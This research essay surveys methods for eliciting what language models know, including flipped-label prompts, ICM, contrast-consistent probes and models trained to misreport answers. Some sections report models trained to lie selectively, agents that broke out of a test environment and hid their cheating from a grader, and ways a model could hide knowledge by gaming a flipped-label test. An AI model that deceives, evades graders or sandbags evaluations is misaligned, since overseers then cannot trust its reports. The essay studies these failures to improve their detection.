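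Wen and colleagues also started some searches on TruthfulQA with labels that were all wrong, which is in effect a flipped-label prompt. A model that followed these labels faithfully would have inverted all the later ones. Accuracy dropped only moderately. Wen and colleagues credit the search's ability to correct early mistakes, but something must also push the search towards the truth rather than further away, and the model's resistance to flipped labels would do that.

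There is another possible reason on TruthfulQA, though. The consistency rule there groups answers by their correct labels, so answers that are all wrong must share a label. One question effectively asks for Europe's biggest city that isn't a capital, and four of the wrong answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. These answers contradict each other, so a model may assign low probability to "True" after all four, even if it can't identify the right city.

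The prior can't help when the model wouldn't think of the wanted concept on its own. To show this, Wen and colleagues had ICM choose the better of two poems, where "better" always meant the poem that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing. A model could probably learn the sun rule from correct demonstrations, but its idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun, so B is about zero and nothing steers the search toward that rule.

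Nobody seems to have run ICM with neutral labels such as "foo" and "bar" instead of "True" and "False". If someone did, it should produce the inverted labelling about half the time on Alpaca or the blog posts. Someone replicating the work reported, in a comment on a forum post about ICM also titled *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, that much seemed to depend on "semantic anchors" such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness". This is what one would expect if the meaning of the words determines which way round the labels go.

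### How much of ICM is necessary?

A researcher in the same forum discussion was at first excited about ICM but, after supervising follow-up work, doubted that mutual predictability contributed much. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined the method's components to see which mattered.

They began with prompts whose labels were random. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example brought a base model to within one percentage point of its accuracy with correct examples. On GSM8K, accuracy leveled off at about 61% with random labels, compared with about 68% with correct ones.

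Min and colleagues argued that random labels mainly show the model the format and the permitted answers. If so, the rest of the model's performance with random labels comes from its prior. On Alpaca, the prior contained nearly everything that the examples could bring out, but on GSM8K, the last seven points seem to require labels that follow the right rule.

The model can provide those labels itself. Shrivastava and colleagues used its answers from one round as demonstrations in the next, and corrected any that contradicted each other. This closed 83 to 100% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correct ones. Their method doesn't compute mutual predictability, but reusing the model's own answers probably increases it.

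*Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (Gadetsky, Atanov et al., 2025) had already reported a similar result. Its method also starts from the model's plain answers and refines them in rounds. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised average accuracy on 13 datasets from 60.1% to 79.3%, compared with 82.6% when the model was given correct demonstrations.

A method that starts from the model's own answers relies directly on the prior to set the direction, so it should do worst where the prior is weak. It fell furthest short on telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where its accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 89.2% for correct demonstrations. The prior had already looked weak on this task in Wei and colleagues' flipped-label experiment. However, Gadetsky and colleagues reached 95.4% on the same task without labels when they trained the model's weights instead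 of prompting it, so a weak prior doesn't always prevent success.

ICM was hard to reproduce. Using the official code and original settings, Shrivastava and colleagues saw the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rise to about 75% and then fall to about 46% before the search had covered 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. A complete inversion would have taken the Alpaca labels from 75% to 25%, so the labels seem to have become unrelated to the concept rather than reversed.

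Stopping the search at its peak would require correct labels to locate the peak. The simple methods have limits too. When the training sets grew from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, training on correct labels gained around ten points, while the unsupervised methods gained much less or got worse. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that larger training runs teach the model something new, which no elicitation method can do.

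### Groupings that have nothing to do with truth

The two groups may not reflect truth at all, which is a more serious problem than not knowing which one to call "true". *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of a question can achieve a perfect CCS loss. For example, a probe could track whether the question has an even number of letters, outputting p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for even questions and the reverse for odd ones. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero.

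The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. To see what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the CCS probes then detected which word was present instead of whether the review was positive. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

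Another experiment came close to flipping labels. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She answered correctly except on texts about companies, which she always mislabeled because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes also gave wrong answers for companies while staying accurate on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic, although the activations still showed traces of Alice's rule.

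Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in better methods. A capable model can represent what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth, so adding more consistency rules would not necessarily rule those beliefs out.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on harder data. They used repeated prompting in place of ICM, since it gives labels of similar accuracy at much lower cost. None of the methods coped reliably with any of their three challenges:

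- **Distracting features.** When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten points. Extra punctuation cost most of them less than five, and a change of tense less than two.
- **Unbalanced examples.** The methods had to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after seeing only safe ones, or 99% safe ones. Almost all did poorly. The best was a probe trained on labelled answers to an easier task, and it did well only in the larger of two models.
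- **Questions without an answer.** The methods were about as confident about political opinions as about the maths solutions.

The most worrying result is that nearly all the methods sorted statements by politicians and other public figures mainly as left- or right-wing, even when the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct. The prompting methods did this too, so asking in ordinary words did not make them sort by truth. This weakens the case for relying on the prior, because B is useful only if the word "true" makes the model lean towards true statements.

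Canavan and colleagues also chose the direction of their unsupervised probes by checking which gave the better result on correct labels. In practice, choosing the direction is the easiest part of the problem. A handful of easy questions with known answers would usually show which of two groups is the true one, so resistance to flipped labels usually isn't needed for this step.

### When the prior favours a popular mistake

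Where the prior favours a popular mistake, B is negative. Suppose a set of 100 claims includes 90 ordinary ones, on which B averages 1 in favour of the correct label, and ten popular myths, on which it averages −3. The Bs add up to 60, so the correct labelling scores higher than its complete inverse. But if D is 2, the margin for the correct label on each myth is −1. ICM would get the overall direction right but get all ten myths wrong. On a set that contained only the myths, the inverted labelling would score higher than the correct one.

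Less resistance would help here. If D were 5, the demonstrations would outweigh the prior, and the correct label on each myth would have a margin of 2. This works only if the model groups the myth with false statements, even though it tends to repeat it. If the model groups the myth with true statements, correct labels on other claims will push its answer on the myth further towards "True".

ICM's high score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions, is encouraging. But these misconceptions are well known, and the consistency rule gave the search some information about the correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect the simple methods to elicit superhuman knowledge, because these methods may fail where a consistent and prominent human belief is wrong.

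ICM's labels also seem to share the model's own mistakes. Wen and colleagues compared them with correct labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. The ICM labels worked much better as demonstrations, probably because they fit the model's understanding of the task. That is a good sign for a method meant to reveal what a model believes, but it also means that anyone who wants correct labels will get systematic errors that are hard to spot.

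### Using resistance directly

No published method seems to use resistance to flipped labels directly for elicitation. Burns and colleagues' test with absurd answers and ICM's test with all-wrong starting labels both checked whether a method still worked when given false labels. Neither test used the model's reaction to those labels as evidence.

Researchers could use this resistance without knowing the correct labels. They would take the two groups of claims that an unsupervised method had found and write two prompts, one labelling the first group "True" and the other labelling the second group "True". For each new claim, they would average the model's margin in favour of "True" over the two prompts. They wouldn't need to know which prompt has the flipped labels, because the average is the same either way.

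Suppose this average is 0.9 for claims in the first group and −0.3 for claims in the second. If the groups are the same size, the model favours "True" by 0.3 overall. Subtracting that bias gives averages of 0.6 and −0.6, so the model leans towards calling the first group true.

The same calculation might help with the harder problem of choosing between groupings. Suppose sorting some claims by political leaning gives D = 4 and B = 0.2, while sorting them by truth gives D = 2 and B = 1. A method that rewards predictability would choose the political labels, because they are easier to predict from one another and have a margin of 4.2 against 3. Ranking the groupings by B would choose truth, because the half-sum cancels the part of the margin that comes from how easily the model learns the labels.

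These numbers are invented, and the idea could fail on real data. The results on public figures' statements suggest that the word "true" may make a model lean towards one political side. If it does, the political grouping would have the larger B as well. The additive account is also least reliable in long prompts, where the half-sum shrinks towards zero. A sensible trial would start with short prompts and with claims whose truth and political leaning the researchers already knew, so they could check which grouping the model resisted inverting.

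## Would it work on a model that misreports what it knows?

Flipped demonstrations can make a model answer wrongly even if it has no tendency to mislead. Removing them from the prompt normally brings back the natural answer. A model might also answer falsely because of its training, perhaps because the people who graded its answers shared a mistake, or because false answers helped it towards some goal. Such a model could answer falsely even without demonstrations, so removing them wouldn't help.

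The flipped-label experiments described so far used models that, as far as anyone knows, had no such training. People who want to elicit latent knowledge worry mostly about models that have had it.

### Two reporters with the same training score

ARC's 2021 report sets its security-camera example in an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system guards a diamond. A model called the predictor forecasts the camera footage. To find out whether the diamond will really still be there, the developers add a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They train the reporter on simple scenes, where people can be sure of the right answer.

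This training might produce what ARC calls a direct translator, which answers by translating the predictor's representation of the room into human terms. It might also produce a human simulator, which gives the answer a person watching the video would give. People judge simple scenes correctly, so on those scenes the two reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake that looks perfect on camera, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is still there.

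ARC argued only that the data doesn't rule out the simulator, not that training would produce it. Mistakes in the human answers would favor the simulator, because it would reproduce them and score higher than the translator.

### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied this with real models by training them to answer falsely on cue. They trained each of eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The training rewarded correct answers when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and a systematic mistake when "Bob" appeared. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 30 + 40 = 80 true and 30 + 40 = 70 false.

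The researchers then trained truth probes on prompts containing Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking.

The best probes recovered 89% of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth. In a harder test, which was closer to the SmartVault case, the researchers trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. On those hard questions, a probe that reproduced Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best transferred probe reached 0.79, which is 75% of the way from the first score to the second. This percentage tended to be higher in more capable models.

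Probes on the middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth when the name changed to Bob, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to tracking the model's false output. The truth was still present in the last layer, though. A probe trained there with correct labels on Bob's prompts scored 0.862, against 0.867 for the equivalent probe on Alice's.

Unsupervised probes did worse. Contrast-Consistent Search recovered 54% of the gap on the hard test when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the data, including the hard questions it is meant to handle.

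These results are encouraging, but the set-up favors the probes. The models also had to answer the same sort of question correctly for Alice, so keeping track of the truth was useful. It would be less useful to a model whose training rewarded only Bob's answers. Several of the prompts also ask directly for Bob's opinion, such as whether he thinks a city is the capital of a region. A model that replies with Bob's opinion is answering that question correctly, which isn't much like lying.

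Later work has tried other kinds of concealment. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data, so the model had to infer it. Both ordinary prompting techniques and methods that read the activations, including the logit lens, were effective at recovering it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, instead of training an outside probe.

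### When a conversation reverses the readout

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, report results that seem to support the opposite conclusion. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions, with nothing else in the prompt. Then they added a short exchange about "opposite day", with an instruction to give the opposite of the real answer, followed by two examples. One example gave an affirmative answer to whether the Earth is larger than the Sun.

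This is close to a flipped-label prompt with two demonstrations. The model's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the probe now rated false answers as more factual than true ones. Two silly examples are unlikely to have changed what the model believes about basic science. The probe had probably learned to detect something like "the answer that fits here", which matches the truth only when the prompt doesn't call for false answers.

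The researchers therefore trained a sturdier probe on examples from both empty prompts and opposite-day prompts. They replayed a conversation in which a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma hadn't written the chatbot's lines, but it processed them as its own earlier replies. By the end of the conversation, the probe's readings for questions about chakras had reversed, and Gemma's accuracy on them had fallen from 77.8% to zero. Its accuracy on general science questions was still 95.0%, and the probe's readings for those stayed roughly the same. A conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect on questions about consciousness.

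Other results suggest that the model was role-playing. In a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the readings reversed with each change of speaker. Stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect than conversations. The reversal was strong in the models with 27 and 12 billion parameters and almost absent in the one with 4 billion. Larger models also follow flipped labels more readily. However, Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations. They also read the activations after the answer was already in the text, so they couldn't check whether these representations caused the model's answers.

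Adding a single sentence to a prompt can change a truth probe's output. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put statements such as "December is during the winter for New York" before a proposed answer to a school science question. They used Llama 2 7B and a probe trained without such premises. Supporting premises raised the probe's average probability that the answer was correct from 0.50 to 0.78, and contradicting premises lowered it to 0.24.

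A model should respond to relevant information, but premises on another subject, or with their letters replaced by random characters, moved the same probe about as much as the real premises. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved this error. Calling a supporting premise "incorrect" also left the answer's probability at 0.59, above its starting value. The model may have relied on its own assessment of the premise instead of the label, or it may just have reacted to the related words.

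Schouten and colleagues found signs that instruction tuning changes this balance. In the later layers of OLMo 7B, the tuned version responded more than the base version to whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. That suggests tuned models are more inclined to accept what the prompt asserts, although tuning made Flan-PaLM less likely to follow flipped labels. The two findings needn't conflict, since a premise provides information about the question, while a flipped label mostly indicates how to answer.

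### How both findings can hold

If a probe is trained only on prompts where the model's expected answer is the truth, we can't tell which of the two it detects. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show how much this matters. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the secret number and a rival the other number.

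| Who asks | Secret number | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns are identical in the ally rows, so a probe trained on those rows could track either column. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt could still read the secret number from the last layer's activations on rival prompts, scoring 1.000. A probe trained only on ally prompts scored 0.006 on the same activations, which could make it look as if the model had inverted its record of the truth.

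The probe's training can matter more than the prompt. In another experiment, two probes for Llama 3.1 8B were both perfect on new ally prompts, but on the same set of rival prompts, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The prompt in the game states the number outright, so the model can retain the truth unusually easily, and the probe may only be reading a copy of the number. When the model had to infer the number, none of the versions tested lied reliably, so the result doesn't yet extend to knowledge from training. The probe trained on both kinds of prompt also had about twice as many training examples.

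Still, the game explains most of the apparent conflict. Mallen and colleagues' middle-layer probes happened to track the truth, and some of their later ones tracked the output, much as GPT-J's early layers gave more accurate answers than its last ones under flipped labels. Lampinen and colleagues' first probe tracked the fitting answer. Their sturdier probe shows that training a probe on one kind of reversal doesn't make it reliable under all of them. But they never trained a probe with correct labels inside the chakras conversation, so they could have missed a record of the truth there.

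Other tests of lie detectors have run into the same problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that several earlier probes learned from data in which the system prompt alone revealed whether a statement was honest. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) asked models to play a dishonest person, which made true statements the unexpected ones, and many probes did poorly.

How a model comes to give false answers also seems to matter. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have believed that an invisible aether carries light. They scaled their probe readings so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning the model on answers in character raised the readings for the figures' false beliefs by only 0.05. Prompts,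 including some with up to 32 question-and-answer pairs about the figure's life, also changed what the model said far more than they changed the readings.

For comparison, the researchers tested models with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. In these models, false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities moved up by 0.28. When challenged, the misaligned model stood by its false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the model fine-tuned to play historical figures. So some training seems to change a model more deeply than role-play does.

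Sturgeon and colleagues' results with prompts look milder than the chakras result. One likely reason is that facts about a figure's life are only indirect evidence of what the figure believed, while the chatbot in the chakras conversation stated its false claims outright.

None of this makes the truth easy to recover, because the most reliable probes were trained with correct labels for prompts where the model answered falsely, and someone who needs to elicit latent knowledge doesn't have those labels.

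### What correct feedback can guarantee

Researchers could also try to train the model to be honest. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, examine this mathematically. They represent the world as a network of variables that cause one another, and assume that the AI has its own version of the network, which may be wrong. An answer about a variable is truthful if it gives the real value, and honest if it gives the value the AI considers most likely. An AI can therefore be honest without being truthful, like a football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman.

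They show that the two coincide when an AI is capable enough and its observations settle the answer, because its picture of the world is then so accurate that its best guess is always right. More generally, if a perfect checker rewards correct answers, the AI does best by giving its honest best guess, even if that guess is sometimes wrong.

Real checkers make mistakes, and the effect depends on whether the AI can predict them. Suppose an engineer marks 1,000 answers about whether pieces of code work, and always misses one type of bug, which occurs in ten of the pieces. An AI that honestly reports those bugs gets 990 marks, while one that predicts the engineer's verdict gets all 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that when mistakes can be learned like this, every AI that gets the best possible score is dishonest. Mistakes that follow no pattern do less harm, because the AI can't raise its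 score by trying to imitate them.

The impossibility result covers the case where the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some on harder code later. An AI that answers honestly and one that predicts the engineer's answers then both get perfect scores in training. A training method that doesn't favor either of two AIs with equal scores may produce either one, so it can't guarantee honesty. This is a precise version of ARC's argument about the two reporters.

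The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that such training may fail, not how likely failure is. Real training methods probably favor some solutions over others, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that use this tendency. It also doesn't rule out feedback based on the AI's activations, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a research direction.

Some of their other assumptions make the problem easier than it is. They assume that the AI and its developers use the same concepts and that every question refers clearly to one variable. The results on when honesty benefits the AI also assume that an answer affects only the AI's reward, which isn't true of a chatbot whose users act on its advice.

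### Flipped labels under Bob's name

Nobody seems to have run a flipped-label test on a quirky model, but the additive account predicts what would happen. Take the claim that 30 + 40 = 80, and suppose that the prior favours "false" by 2 when the prompt names Alice and "true" by 2 when it names Bob. Suppose also that the demonstrations add or subtract 1.5. These are the margins in favour of the correct answer, "false":

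| Name in the prompt | Correct demonstrations | Flipped demonstrations | Half-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Bob | −0.5 | −3.5 | −2 |

Under Bob's name, the model would resist the correct labels and accept the flipped ones. A researcher who didn't know about the training would conclude that the model believed the sum was 80. A model that had sincerely learned a popular myth would show the same pattern, so the test can't distinguish a false belief from a trained false report. The test measures which answer the model tends to give, and Bob's training changed that tendency.

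Misreporting may have less effect on what the model can learn from demonstrations. Researchers could keep Bob's name in the prompt, label correct sums "foo" and Bob's sums "bar", and see whether the model learns the difference. If it does, it can still tell correct sums from Bob's. This test would work rather like a truth probe written as a prompt, and it would have the same weakness. If the demonstrations include only claims that people can check, "foo" could come to mean either "true" or "what a person would accept", and these meanings would lead to different labels on claims that are too hard for people to check.

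The quirky models are public, so this experiment would take fairly little work. It would show whether resistance tracks the truth, Bob's mistakes or some mixture, and whether the demonstrations stop the model from making Bob's mistakes.

### A model that recognises the test

Bob's mistakes are at least automatic. A flipped-label test would be much less useful on a model that took the test into account when choosing its answers, because it could control both its errors and its speed of learning.

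A model could easily hide what it knows by treating the labels as arbitrary and following whatever rule the demonstrations showed. It would then find correct and flipped labels equally easy, and the gap that suggested a prior in Qwen3-32B would disappear. This would look like normal behaviour, since capable models may follow simple flips quickly anyway. The model could also fake a belief by giving the same answer whatever the demonstrations showed.

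Fornasiere and colleagues collect several recent reports from AI companies that give evidence that models can recognise tests. Anthropic found that its recent models can tell training from deployment, and that most long coding sessions at the start of one stage of training showed awareness of the grader. During a cybersecurity test, agents running on an OpenAI model broke out of their test environment and into another company's servers. In their reasoning, the agents discussed how to pass the grader and keep it from noticing that they had cheated.

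A model that notices graders would probably also recognize a long list of obviously wrong labels as a test. This is an inference, since these reports concern coding and hacking tasks rather than labelled examples.

Jayabahu's game provides some evidence that models are able to misreport what they know. Gemma 2 9B learned from rewards alone to lie to one kind of listener and not another. It answered with a single letter and had no room to reason in writing, so asking for one-word answers doesn't prevent selective lying. Adjusting a whole learning curve across many prompts might be harder, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether a model can do it, or whether any model has done it unprompted.

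Researchers could test this by training a model to hide a particular fact, rewarding it for showing no gap between correct and flipped labels on statements about that fact. They would then try prompt formats and label words not used in training. If the gap came back, the flipped-label test would have some value against a model trained to defeat it. If it didn't, but a truth probe could still detect the fact in the model's activations, probing would be the better method.
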